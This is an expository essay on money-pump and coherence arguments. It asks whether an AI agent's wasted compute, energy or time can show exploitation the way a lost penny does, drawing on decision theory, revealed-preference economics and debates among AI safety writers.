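# Compute, time, energy and open options as substitutes for money in judging whether an AI agent was exploited

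## What it means to exploit an agent, and how a money pump shows it

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent where it began but with less money. An agent here is anything that chooses among options to pursue a goal, such as a person, a firm or a program. Philosophers and economists use money pumps to argue that some patterns of preference are irrational, and writers on artificial intelligence use them to reason about what capable AI agents will be like. But an AI agent may have no use for money. It may well have a use for computing power, time, energy or the freedom to choose later, which raises the question of whether losing any of these could play the same role in the argument as losing money.

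Suppose an agent has made three trades and now holds exactly what it held at the start. What shows that it lost anything?

### Going round in a circle

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) illustrates a money pump with a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Preferring one thing to another means, roughly, choosing it when both are on offer. The diner is about to get a slice of mushroom and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The seller then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both for free, and the diner accepts each time. The diner now has the original slice and one penny less. The same trades can be repeated, and a hundred rounds would cost the diner a dollar.

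Without the penny, the diner makes three free swaps and ends up with the slice they started with. An onlooker might find the diner fickle but could not point to any loss.

The diner's preferences are circular, so no ranking from best to worst fits them. No utility function fits them either. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options, so onion would have to score above pineapple, pineapple above mushroom, and mushroom above onion, which would put onion above itself. Only the comparisons between scores matter, so doubling every score or adding a million to each would not change the diner's choices. Leaving ties aside, there are six consistent rankings of the three toppings, and a diner with any of them would never pay for a series of trades that ended with the original topping. Yudkowsky's argument gives no reason to favour one ranking over another.

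The diner has followed a dominated strategy, which is a course of action that does worse than another available one in some respect the agent values, and better in none. The diner could have kept the first slice and the penny throughout. Yudkowsky gives a second example that involves no money. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 1 orange and 5 apples, 3 fewer apples than she started with, because she gave four apples for each orange and got back only two for one and three for the other. If she values apples at all, she would have done better to refuse every trade, however much she values oranges.

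Preferences can be exploitable without being circular. When outcomes are uncertain, the standard theory says an agent should multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total, called its expected utility. Many people's choices do not fit this theory. In Yudkowsky's version of the Allais paradox, most people prefer a guaranteed $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the utility of winning nothing is zero, the first preference requires that u($1M) > 0.9 × u($5M). The second requires that 0.45 × u($5M) > 0.5 × u($1M), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × u($5M) > u($1M), which contradicts the first.

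A money pump for these preferences uses a coin and a switch. If the coin lands heads, the player gets nothing. If it lands tails, the player gets the prize selected by the switch, which starts on the certain $1 million. Before the toss, the player faces the second pair of gambles and pays a penny to move the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the coin lands tails, the player then faces the first pair and pays another penny to move the switch back. The player has lost two cents, and the switch is where it started. If the coin lands heads, the player has lost one cent and would have won nothing under either setting.

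A natural reply is that an agent that foresees the later offers would stop trading in time. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts this reply for the simple version of the pump. A diner with foresight knows that taking the onion slice means ending up with mushroom and a penny poorer, so it prefers to stop at pineapple. It has then paid a penny for a slice it prefers to the one it had.

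Gustafsson's repair is to ask for the payment first. Put in terms of the pizza, the diner holds mushroom, and the seller makes up to three offers:

1. Pay a penny, keep the mushroom, and the dealing ends.
2. If the diner refuses that, swap the mushroom for onion.
3. If the diner refuses that too, swap the mushroom for pineapple.

The diner reasons backwards from the third offer, where it would take the pineapple because it prefers pineapple to mushroom. Refusing the second offer therefore means getting pineapple, and since the diner prefers onion to pineapple, it would accept the second offer. Refusing the first offer therefore means getting onion. The diner prefers mushroom to onion, even at the cost of a penny, so it pays. It could have kept the mushroom for nothing by refusing all three offers. Foresight does not help, because the diner correctly predicts that if it refused the first offer,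 it would accept the second.

The example assumes that the agent's preference for mushroom over onion is strong enough to survive the loss of a penny. If it isn't, the example needs a smaller payment or a stronger preference. *A confusion about preference orderings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the agent's past trades must not change what it now wants. The payment need not be money. Gustafsson uses the general term "souring" for a version of an option that differs only in being certainly worse in some dimension the agent cares about. The argument relies on the principle that it is irrational to pay knowingly, "in some currency you care about", for what one could have kept for free.

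### Losing without an opponent

Exploitation doesn't require a pizza seller either. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who wrote some of the earliest work on how advanced AI systems would tend to behave, defined exploitation without mentioning money or a second party. In Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, a system counts as exploited when it gives up resources and gets nothing that, by its own values, makes up for them. His example is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It drives from city to city, using up time and energy without ever improving its position by its own values, even though no one set up the situation or profits from it.

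Omohundro adds that adversaries have a reason to look for such weaknesses and use them to take money. Competition in markets, like natural selection among species, tends to remove the weaknesses that rivals are already using. He argues that a system able to rewrite itself would also try to remove weaknesses that nobody has found yet.

Yudkowsky reaches the same conclusion in a footnote about why it is bad for a penny to belong to one person instead of another. He answers that the penny can stand for the time the diner wasted moving slices around, which neither the seller nor anyone else gained.

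Omohundro's earlier lecture, *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), combines two steps when it takes the basic content of the expected utility theorem to be that an agent is open to this kind of loss unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility. The theorem derives a utility function from a few axioms about preference. Separate arguments, including money pumps, are needed to show that an agent loses anything by breaking an axiom. Gustafsson finds compelling money pumps for three of the four axioms he uses. For the fourth, continuity, he has what he calls almost a money-pump argument.

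An agent can also be open to loss without losing anything. Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent with incoherent beliefs has little to fear if it expects no clever bookmakers or never bets, and that making its beliefs coherent would take effort. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly observe in *AI prediction case study 5* that people fall for extended warranties but do not usually lose money repeatedly to the same blatant trick. These points don't affect Gustafsson's argument, because he asks whether a set of preferences is rational, and for that one possible situation is enough. But they matter a good deal for judging whether a particular agent has in fact lost something.

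### Other ways to end up with less

Agents often lose things without anyone exploiting them in this sense, and Omohundro's one-line definition needs some care to exclude those cases.

An agent that gives up one apple for a coin toss that returns three apples on heads has made a good trade, even if the coin lands tails and it loses the apple. That loss is bad luck, because the agent received the chance of winning as its compensating benefit. In another example from Yudkowsky, an agent thinks a coin is 60% likely to land heads and 70% likely to land tails. Someone offers it 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails. The agent values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it gives up a whole apple and gets 0.8 back however the coin lands. Unlike the first agent, it loses in every case, and it could have worked that out beforehand.

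Deceit is harder to exclude on the wording alone. A buyer who pays for a fresh slice and gets a stale one has lost money through its own choice and gained nothing it values. Yet there may be nothing wrong with its preferences, only with what it was led to believe. Gustafsson deals with this by requiring that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance, and that the exploiter use no knowledge about what will happen that the agent lacks. His opening example at least involves no lies. A dean charges a job candidate $20 for each of three contract swaps that lead back to the original contract, taking $60 in total.

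An agent that spends resources and ends up where it began has not necessarily been exploited, because it may value what it did along the way. Somebody who likes long drives may use up a tank of petrol going from Memphis to Chicago to New York and back, and get the drive they wanted. A participant in *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, another LessWrong discussion, sets the strict condition that the agent must end with less than it started with, including intangibles. The essay *On Money-Pump Arguments* considers an agent that pays to move round a circle of cities, and argues that such a scheme exploits the agent only if the options in it match the things the agent actually values. If the agent values the journey, describing the options only as cities leaves out what it paid for.

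The word also has a moral sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines as taking unfair advantage of someone. The entry also notes that nobody condemns a chess player for exploiting a hole in an opponent's defence. Taking unfair advantage of someone can still leave both sides better off. In a case from John Locke, a merchant sells the captain of a ship in distress an anchor worth 100 pounds for 5,000. The merchant acts wrongly, but the captain chooses well if he would rather lose 5,000 pounds than the ship, and this is not a money pump. The agent circling between Memphis, New York and Chicago, by contrast, loses steadily, and there is nobody to accuse of unfairness.

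### When the agent's values are inconsistent or unknown

Most of these distinctions depend on the phrase "by its own values", which is least clear in the cases that matter most. Each of the diner's trades brought a slice it preferred to the one before, so the penny looks like a modest price for three improvements. But the penny looks wasted if we compare what the diner held at the start with what it held at the end. Both judgments use the diner's own preferences, which conflict with each other, so it is not obvious why we should favor the second.

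The best answer seems to be that the diner has a settled preference in the second comparison, between a slice of mushroom with a penny and the same slice without it, even though their preferences among the pizzas run in a circle. The charge of exploitation depends on a preference that the inconsistency doesn't affect, and in the pizza case that is the preference for more money.

It may be hard to tell whether an unfamiliar agent has been exploited. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh note that any sequence of decisions maximizes some utility function, if a sufficiently complicated or obscure one is allowed. An observer who sees a machine going in circles can therefore always suppose that it values circling. Gustafsson rules this out by treating two outcomes as the same whenever it would be irrational to care about the difference between them. This works for pizza and job contracts, where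 people broadly agree on what is worth caring about. It helps less with a machine whose goals nobody knows, and which may not care about losing a penny.

We could get around the difficulty by finding something whose loss sets an agent back almost regardless of what it wants. This requires distinguishing final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from means, which it values for what they help it achieve. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose only final goal is to win chess games against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, but it values neither for its own sake.

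Bostrom generalized the point and named it the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that certain means raise an agent's chances of getting what it wants "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The final goals can be as odd as counting the grains of sand on a particular island or calculating digits of pi without end. Bostrom's list of means includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. The thesis applies most broadly to resources, because an agent with mature technology could use time, space, matter and free energy (energy available to do work) for almost any goal. Bostrom offered the thesis as a way to predict what an agent will do when its final goals are unknown, not as a test of whether the agent has lost anything.

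## What money contributes to the test

A missing penny can show that the diner lost something by trading pizza slices in a circle, but only because money has several properties that the example takes for granted:

1. Amounts add up across decisions.
2. More is better, other things equal.
3. The agent doesn't care how the money goes, only how much is left.
4. The smallest payment is small enough for each of the agent's preferences to outweigh it.
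5. A unit is worth as much to the agent at the last trade as at the first.
6. The agent itself controls the holding.

John Wentworth, who writes on the theory of agents, identified the first two properties as what lets money measure utility, and he thinks other widely useful resources could measure it too. The other four properties are easy to overlook because pennies nearly always have them.

### How the pump fails without each property

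In Yudkowsky's fruit example, Alice finished with 3 fewer apples and the same single orange. If the last trade had brought her 3 plums instead of 3 apples, she would have finished with 6 fewer apples and 3 more plums, and nobody could call that a loss without knowing how much she likes plums. The original example shows a loss because the apples she received in one trade can be subtracted from the apples she gave up in another.

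The second property fails for anyone who has no use for more money. Gustafsson notes in *Money-Pump Arguments* that freely losing money isn't irrational if you don't prefer having more of it. The property can also fail for someone who cares about money. One of Wentworth's commenters points out that people often want to be richer than their peers, not just rich. If the diner cared only about being richer than the neighbors, a seller who took a penny from everybody in the street wouldn't harm the diner.

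A diner who likes the seller may be glad to give them the pennies. Each penny then buys something the diner wants, so the missing money is not evidence of a loss. An agent may also care about how it came to have less. Suppose the seller charges only for the last swap, which would return the diner's original slice. A diner who hates being pumped might refuse that swap for this reason alone and keep the penny. Gustafsson considers such a preference irrational, because by the last swap the diner can no longer keep the original slice for free, and that lost chance is a sunk cost that should not affect the choice. Even if he is right, a machine might still care about its own history.

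If the smallest coin were a ten-dollar piece, and no difference between toppings mattered that much to the diner, the diner would refuse every paid swap and lose nothing by having circular preferences. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up some amount, perhaps a tiny one, to get it. When the smallest coin is too large, he suggests payment by lottery. The diner might accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying $10, which costs a cent on average. The seller collects only occasionally but still risks nothing. Small payments can also add up to a large loss. If the preferences stay circular when the same extra penny is added to every option, Gustafsson can lengthen the pump until the agent pays over a million dollars for something it could have kept.

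If the government abolishes the penny at midnight and the shops have already shut, a diner who hands over three pennies at eleven o'clock loses nothing they could have used. Changes in what money is worth cause more trouble when money flows in both directions. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024) describes a shopper who buys one unit each of two goods when they cost $1 each, and two units of each when they cost $2. In each period, a trader could sell the shopper the basket they choose and buy the other basket at that period's prices. The trader would lose $2 in the first period and make $4 in the second, for a profit of $2 with no change in stock.

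The shopper may have lost nothing, even though the dollar total shows a loss and the purchases look like a money pump. The second period could be a festive season, when the shopper reasonably wants more of both goods despite the higher prices. The purchases also fit unchanging tastes if a dollar was worth at least twice as much to the shopper in the first period as in the second.

Finally, an employee might go round the circle with the company's money. This makes the company poorer, but whether the employee loses anything depends on what the employee wants for the company. Another of Wentworth's commenters observes that resources help an agent when it controls them and worsen its prospects when an enemy does. Paying a penny to an enemy may therefore harm the agent more than simply losing the penny.

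### Whether each unit must be worth the same

Wentworth's commenters disagreed about whether a resource's value to the agent has to be proportional to its quantity. One thought the argument required this, and objected that most people get less and less out of each extra unit of almost anything. Another replied that it is enough if the agent can exchange the resource for things it cares about and never prefers having less of it. This commenter added that if we know how utility grows with the quantity, we can convert one into the other. A third agreed that each dollar must be better to have than not, but said that it needn't be better by the same amount as other dollars.

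The second and third commenters seem right about detecting a loss, but the agent's utility has to rise with every unit of money. "Never prefers less" is slightly too weak, because an agent with more money than it can use may meet that condition and still lose nothing by giving away the surplus.

U(x, m) is the diner's utility from holding slice x and m dollars. A full circle of trades takes the diner from (x, m) to (x, m − k), where k is the total paid. If utility always rises with money, then U(x, m − k) < U(x, m) for any positive k. This inequality holds whether utility rises steeply or gently, in a straight line or a curve.

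The size of the loss is U(x, m) − U(x, m − k), which depends on the utility curve. If utility grows with the logarithm of money, falling from $100 to $50 reduces the agent's utility by the same amount as falling from $10 to $5, because both halve its holding. In dollars, the first loss is ten times as large. For an agent with a given starting holding, losing more dollars is still worse than losing fewer, but the dollar count doesn't measure how much worse, and it can mislead us when we compare agents with different holdings.

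Lanier and colleagues' results help settle the dispute. They describe a second shopper, in addition to the festive one, who buys 1 unit of the first good and 2 of the second when the prices are $1 and $2. When the prices change to $2 and $1, this shopper buys 2 units of the first good and 1 of the second. The shopper spends $5 each time, buying more of whichever good is more expensive. Buying the same two baskets in the opposite order would have cost $4 each time. A trader can therefore make $1 in each period, without the losing round that exploiting the festive shopper required.

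According to Lanier and colleagues, a shopper is safe from both kinds of pump exactly when their purchases fit a utility function in which each dollar spent lowers utility by the same amount. If the shopper has to be safe only from pumps in which the trader never has a losing round, the purchases need to fit just an ordinary utility function that rises with the quantity of goods. So money's worth has to be proportional to its amount when we set a gain at one time against a loss at another. If the agent never gains money at any step, it is enough that more money is worth more.

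### Arguments that avoid money

Philosophers can avoid most of these complications because they stipulate what the agent cares about. Gustafsson's arguments need only a soured option, which by definition is worse in some way the agent cares about. He states that money has no special relationship to rationality. In the version where the seller asks for payment first, the agent pays once and trading ends, so there are no amounts to add up and no later trades at which the payment's value could differ.

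Dutch book arguments apply the same idea to beliefs. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable by the agent's own probabilities but together guarantee it a loss. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) measures how exploitable a set of probabilities is by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit staked. Yudkowsky's agent, for example, assigns 60% to heads and 70% to tails. The bettor sells it two bets, one paying half a unit on heads and the other half a unit on tails. The agent values these at 0.30 and 0.35, so it pays 0.65. It gets back 0.50 however the coin lands, and the bettor makes 0.15.

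If the stakes are in dollars, a critic can object that a dollar won may be worth less to the agent than a dollar lost. Some versions of the argument avoid this by stating the stakes in utility, which makes every unit worth the same by definition. This works when the agent's preferences are consistent and only its beliefs are in question. Utility can't replace the penny in the pizza case, because no utility function fits the diner's circular preferences.

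These arguments are sound about the unit of loss, but they don't help an observer of an unfamiliar agent. Gustafsson's argument requires only that soured options be possible, so nobody has to produce one. An observer who sees an agent swap one thing for another can't tell whether the second is a soured version of the first without already knowing what the agent cares about. Utility is no easier to observe, since we have to infer it from the agent's choices.

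Money is different because the observer can see and count it. Wentworth uses this to answer the objection that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. If someone spends $3 swapping toppings and ends up with the one they started with, then either they have no utility function over toppings, or they don't always prefer more money given the same toppings. They might still have a utility function over something else, such as their history of swaps, but the $3 rules out the simplest account of what they want.

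### Putting a number on the loss

Economists have used money to measure how inconsistent real shoppers are. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, proposed a money pump index, which is the amount a trader could extract from a shopper's inconsistent purchases, as a share of what the shopper spent on them. For a cycle of n purchases, with basket xₖ bought at prices pₖ, it is

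Σ pₖ · (xₖ − xₖ₊₁) / Σ pₖ · xₖ

where the basket after the last is the first one again. The shopper who always bought more of the dearer good could lose $2 on spending of $10, so their index is 20%.

The data came from supermarket checkouts in a Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993. Echenique and colleagues grouped the food purchases of 494 households into four-week periods and looked for cycles of up to four purchases. They found that 396 of the households had made choices that no single utility function could explain. The index for these violations was typically about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 out of an average of $213 a month. No trader actually took this money; the index uses a hypothetical trader to measure how inconsistent the choices were.

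They then asked whether errors in the recorded prices could explain the violations. The data gave shelf prices, which leave out coupon discounts, so they used the variation in those discounts to estimate the error. No violation was large enough to reject the hypothesis that the household was rational. The test tends to reject too rarely, but they had to cut the assumed error to a fifth of that estimate before it rejected even about 5% of the cases.

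The test also assumes that an extra dollar would have been worth the same to the household at each purchase (the fifth property listed above). This seems reasonable for groceries. If it were false, a household might look inconsistent only because money was tighter in some months than in others.

An older measure is the critical cost efficiency index, which the economist S. N. Afriat proposed in 1973. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat’s Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) describes it as by far the most widely used index of its kind. The index assumes that buying one basket when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. If we treat the shopper's budgets as smaller, fewer baskets count as affordable, and the purchases reveal fewer preferences that could conflict. Afriat's index is roughly the largest fraction of the actual budgets at which the conflicts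 disappear. For the shopper who bought more of whichever good was more expensive, the basket they passed over always cost $4 out of a $5 budget, so the index is 0.8.

A shopper with an index of 0.8 may have wasted more than 20% of their money. *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives an example in which a shopper spends $1 on each of two occasions. The basket they didn't choose would have cost 50 cents on the first occasion and 80 cents on the second. The index is again 0.8, because shrinking the budgets to 80% removes one of the two conflicting preferences, which is enough to end the conflict. But the shopper could have bought the same two baskets in the opposite order for $1.30 instead of $2, a saving of 35%, which is also their money pump index.

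In Polisson and Quah's more careful reading, an index of 0.9 means that, for any well-behaved utility function we attribute to the shopper, they could have reached the same utility for almost 10% less on at least one occasion. This doesn't mean they overspent by 10% in total. The index is also a poor measure of how often someone is inconsistent. In Echenique's example, a shopper who follows the same preferences in nine periods out of ten and one who switches between two sets of preferences every period both score 0.8.

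The two indices can differ even more over longer cycles, because Afriat's index depends on the weakest link in a cycle, while the money pump index adds up the losses at every link. Echenique, Lee and Shum give an example with three purchases in which Afriat's index is a perfect 1 while the money pump index can be made arbitrarily close to 100%.

A tiny change in what someone buys can make the money pump index jump, which Andrews considers a disadvantage for evaluating and training language models. The index is also hard to calculate. The 26 periods in the supermarket data allow about 4.4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles, so the search covered only cycles of up to four purchases. In a comment on *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that finding the mean or median index over all of a household's violations is impractical for large datasets.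 Lanier and colleagues suggest instead measuring the most a trader could extract without a losing round, which a simple linear program can calculate.

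## The argument for counting widely useful resources instead

Wentworth made his case for putting other resources in money's place in 2022, and called anything that can play this part a "measuring stick of utility". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent's choices can show inconsistency only when we set them against something the agent wants more of.
2. Some resources, such as money and energy, help with nearly any goal, so nearly any agent wants more of them, if only as means.
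3. An agent that ends up in a state it could have reached with less of these resources, however the world turned out, has therefore wasted the difference, whatever its goal.

The words "however the world turned out" exclude an agent that was only being careful. A delivery robot that carries a heavy spare battery in case of a detour, and then finds the road open, has used more energy than it needed. It couldn't have known that in advance, though, and without the battery a detour would have stranded it. But a robot that drives from the depot to the warehouse, to the station and back to the depot, doing nothing at any stop, could have saved the energy however the world turned out by staying where it was.

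Wentworth also uses spending to infer what an agent prefers. If it spends energy to get from one place to another, it counts as preferring the second place. The circling robot then has the same circular preferences as the pizza diner, and the energy it loses corresponds to the diner's penny. This works only if energy meets the conditions that money met, such as adding up across trips.

Wentworth describes his argument as intuitive and qualitative, not mathematical. If a resource helps with nearly every goal, losing it is a loss for nearly every agent, so "whatever its goal" is a little too strong. When we don't know what an agent wants, missing energy is evidence that it has lost something, and the more goals energy serves, the stronger that evidence is.

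### An administrator who doesn't care about money

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible and doesn't care about money. He has a budget of $100 million and a long list of ways to spend it. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and will save 3 lives. A liver for a five-year-old named Johnny costs $1 million and will save 1 life. Training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and will save an expected 100 lives.

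Suppose Robert pays for the liver and turns down ten dialysis machines. He has saved 1 life with money that could have saved 30. Yudkowsky claims that, in general, if Robert saves as many lives as he can, his choices will fit some constant price per life, say $500,000. He will take the options that save lives for less than that and refuse those that cost more. If no constant price fits, he could save more people by spending the same money differently.

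Robert needn't have any price in mind. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life, refuses every option above $600,000 and never meets one in between, his choices fit a price of $510,000 as well as one of $590,000. The claim also holds only if each option is small compared with the budget. Robert doesn't have $200 million, so he would have to pass up a chance to save 100,000 lives for that amount, even though it is only $2,000 per life.

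A wasted dollar is a loss to Robert because it could have bought something else on his list. Wentworth concludes from this example that an agent need not want resources for their own sake, as long as it can spend them on something it does want.

The example also shows a limit of counting dollars. Robert spends $100 million whether he chooses well or badly, so the lost lives won't show up in the hospital's accounts. We could say that he paid $1 million for a life when $100,000 would have saved three, but this assumes that he values all lives equally. An observer who thought he cared especially about Johnny would see nothing wrong. But if Robert paid twice for the same training course, the second payment would leave the hospital $10,000 poorer and otherwise unchanged, and we could call that a waste while knowing very little about his goals. Wentworth's argument applies most directly to this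 kind of waste.

Partial knowledge of the goal can also be enough, as it was with Alice's fruit. Suppose Robert gives up saving 8 old people to save 2 children, and elsewhere twice gives up saving one child to save 2 old people. Compared with making none of these trades, he saves the same number of children and 4 fewer old people, which is worse if he values old people's lives at all.

### An agent that wants to go in circles

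The main objection to the argument is that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave a simple recipe in 2018. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would in fact do a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step by doing what it does anyway, and any other behaviour would score less. The circling robot and a robot that only twitches each maximize a function of this kind.

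Wentworth's answer about the $3 spent on toppings also applies to the robot. The missing energy rules out the simplest account of what the robot wants, but not the possibility that it likes the route. We can call the energy wasted only if we have another reason to think the robot wants energy and doesn't value the trip.

Wentworth doesn't worry much about agents that like going in circles, because the systems worth treating as agents are those that steer part of the world into a small range of states, and a system that throws energy away won't be very good at that. A rock could be said to "optimize" for being a rock, but it isn't useful to think of it that way. This is a reason to expect few capable agents to value going in circles, but it doesn't show that an agent that does value it has lost anything. Such an agent seems to be getting what it values in return for the energy it uses.

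A later critic of Shah's argument considered how agents are formed instead. Developers who train an AI system by grading its outcomes penalize strategies that go in circles, and natural selection does much the same to animals. Neither process is likely to produce an agent with an overwhelming preference for going in circles. Another commenter agreed, but pointed out that this adds a separate premise, that the agent cares about outcomes. That seems right, and it means an agent's training can help us decide whether its missing energy was a loss.

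### What Shah and Wentworth each conceded

Shah and Wentworth argued about this in comments on Yudkowsky's essay. In a review of the essay, Wentworth had summarized the theorems behind it as the claim that a system either behaves like an expected utility maximizer or throws away resources. He thought it "wildly misleading" to say that all behaviour maximizes expected utility. He said we can always make that true, but only by choosing a trivial notion of resources and outcomes.

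Shah replied that he had been attacking a narrower argument, which tries to show that AI will be dangerous from the bare assumption that it is intelligent and therefore coherent. He complained that people who make this argument often slip in an assumption about resources without defending it. He accepted that the theorems tell us something about an agent's behaviour if we add three assumptions:

- We know what the resources are.
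- The agent has no preferences about how it uses them.
- The agent does have preferences about other things that the resources can affect.

Wentworth asked how narrow a setting Shah could have in mind, since limited resources are everywhere and even an *E. coli* bacterium has to use them efficiently. Shah conceded that it will often be obvious what counts as a limited resource for any particular system, and that the theorems have content in such cases. He also agreed that his slogan about all behaviour is misleading in isolation, and that it is no longer empty if we know what the system would have done in other circumstances. He still thought the abstract argument for AI risk failed.

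Wentworth accepted that the theorems do not rule out AI systems that work as mere tools. His account of the theorems also supports much of Shah's argument. In that account, they turn a choice of resources and outcomes into a notion of utility maximization, so a trivial choice gives a trivial result. Wentworth had already written in his review that the existence of suitable resources is an assumption. He thought that instrumental convergence strongly supports it, but that the argument involves "some highly nontrivial steps". He ended by calling Shah's answer fair and saying that they basically agreed.

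Whether an agent counts as exploited therefore depends mostly on which resource the observer chooses to count. An observer who counted kilometres driven as a resource would find the circling robot better off after every lap. The theorems allow this choice, but we reject it because we know that kilometres driven, unlike energy, are not useful for many things.

Choosing a sensible resource doesn't settle every case, as the bacterium shows. In the AXRP podcast interview *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth explains how *E. coli* finds sugar. The bacterium is so small that its measurements of the sugar around it are very noisy, so it tracks the concentration over time. It keeps swimming while the concentration rises. When the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles on the spot and sets off in a random direction. A fair test of whether it wasted energy compares its swimming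 with what it could have achieved using the information it had, rather than with the shortest route to the sugar. The bacterium has no map of the sugar, and that route would have been wrong if the sugar had been somewhere else.

### Inconsistency without a resource

Some of Wentworth's readers questioned his starting point. One objected that anyone can notice circular preferences without a measuring stick. Another asked why circular preferences would be a problem if the agent lost nothing by having them.

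*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) supports the first reader, because it detects inconsistency without any resource, trade or opponent. In the theorem, an agent moves between states for a fixed number of steps, and its current state and action determine the next state. The agent places values only on the final state. Its policy specifies an action for every state at every time. The theorem shows that some policies can't be the best for any such values, unless the agent values all final states equally.

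Suppose an agent can move from any state to any other in a single step but always stays where it is. If this policy is the best one, state A must be worth at least as much as state B, because the agent stays in A when it could move to B. B must also be worth at least as much as A, because the agent stays in B when it could move to A. The same holds for every pair of states, so the policy is best only if the agent doesn't care where it ends up.

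The general proof works backwards from the final states. The value of an earlier state is the value of the best final state the agent can still reach from it. Suppose the agent could move to either X or Y from two different states, and it chooses X from one and Y from the other. If its policy is optimal, X and Y must have equal value, and so must the final states it reaches from them. If enough of these equalities link together, all the final states must have equal value.

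Circular preferences have the same effect. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* describes a system that always swaps a cookie for a carrot, a carrot for a pizza and a pizza for a cookie. Like the diner's toppings, the three foods can't be ranked from best to worst, so these swaps can be its best choices only if it values all three equally. But if we assume that an indifferent system would choose at random, always making the same swaps means it has strict preferences, and no set of values for the foods can fit them.

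So Wentworth's first premise is too strong as a claim about inconsistency, but the second reader's question remains. The theorem doesn't establish whether the agent is indifferent between the final states. If it is, it loses nothing; otherwise, there is some starting point from which it will do worse than it could have, but the theorem doesn't show which outcome it would have preferred. The theorem also extends to agents that are only nearly optimal. Roughly, if an agent always gets within some small amount of the best value available, inconsistent choices between X and Y show that their values differ by no more than that amount.

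The two approaches also lead to different judgements of the agent that always stays put. It uses no energy, so counting energy gives no reason to fault it. By the theorem, its policy is pointless, but only because moving has no downside in the example. If moving used up energy that the agent wanted to keep, staying put could be its best policy.

The theorem assumes that the agent values only final states, and this assumption takes the place of a resource. If the agent could also value what happens on the way, any policy would be best for some set of values, because we could suppose that each action the policy takes brings a reward large enough to outweigh everything later. Shah's recipe works in much the same way. Many agents probably care about both final states and the steps before them. A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* gives the example of Bob, who wants to get out of debt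 eventually but also to act with honour and integrity all the time.

The theorem's proof also requires that the agent always know which state it is in. And an observer would need to know what the agent would do in states it may never visit. To count resources, an observer needs to know only what the agent did and that it could have reached the same state using fewer resources. But this method needs a similar assumption about values, because it treats two routes to the same state as equally good.

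### What an agent with no losses may still lack

An agent that never wastes anything may still have no utility function. In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems that people usually cite for the claim that an agent must either maximize expected utility or follow dominated strategies, and found that none of them states this. Several do not mention dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

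Preferences can easily be incomplete. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album, and still have none if we add a dollar to the egg. If they were exactly indifferent, the added dollar would make them prefer the egg. No utility function fits these preferences, because the album would have to score the same as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar, yet the person prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

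The person could lose the dollar in two swaps, trading the egg and the dollar for the album and then the album for the egg alone, without having a preference against either swap. Thornley's solution is never to choose something worse than an option already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, the person refuses the egg alone and keeps the album, which doesn't go against their preferences because they don't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley shows that this rule blocks every pump based on incomplete preferences. He also shows that it never forces the agent to act against a preference, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming and can reason backwards from them.

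*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete those preferences. Thornley objected in a comment that the argument considers only one decision rule, in which the agent has several utility functions and refuses any trade that even one of them ranks as worse. An agent following that rule would keep the egg when offered the album, and so might miss a later chance to swap the album for the egg and a dollar. Thornley's own rule doesn't require the agent to refuse the album.

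A record of the agent's spending would not show the missed dollar, because the agent spent nothing. To find such losses, an observer has to know which offers the agent could have accepted.

Wentworth uses markets as an example of a system that nobody can pump and that has no utility function. In the AXRP interview, he imagines a market whose traders together hold 100 Apple shares and 100 Google shares. After some trading, they hold 150 of each. The rate at which they will now exchange one for the other depends on which trades they made, because trading also changes how wealth is divided among them.

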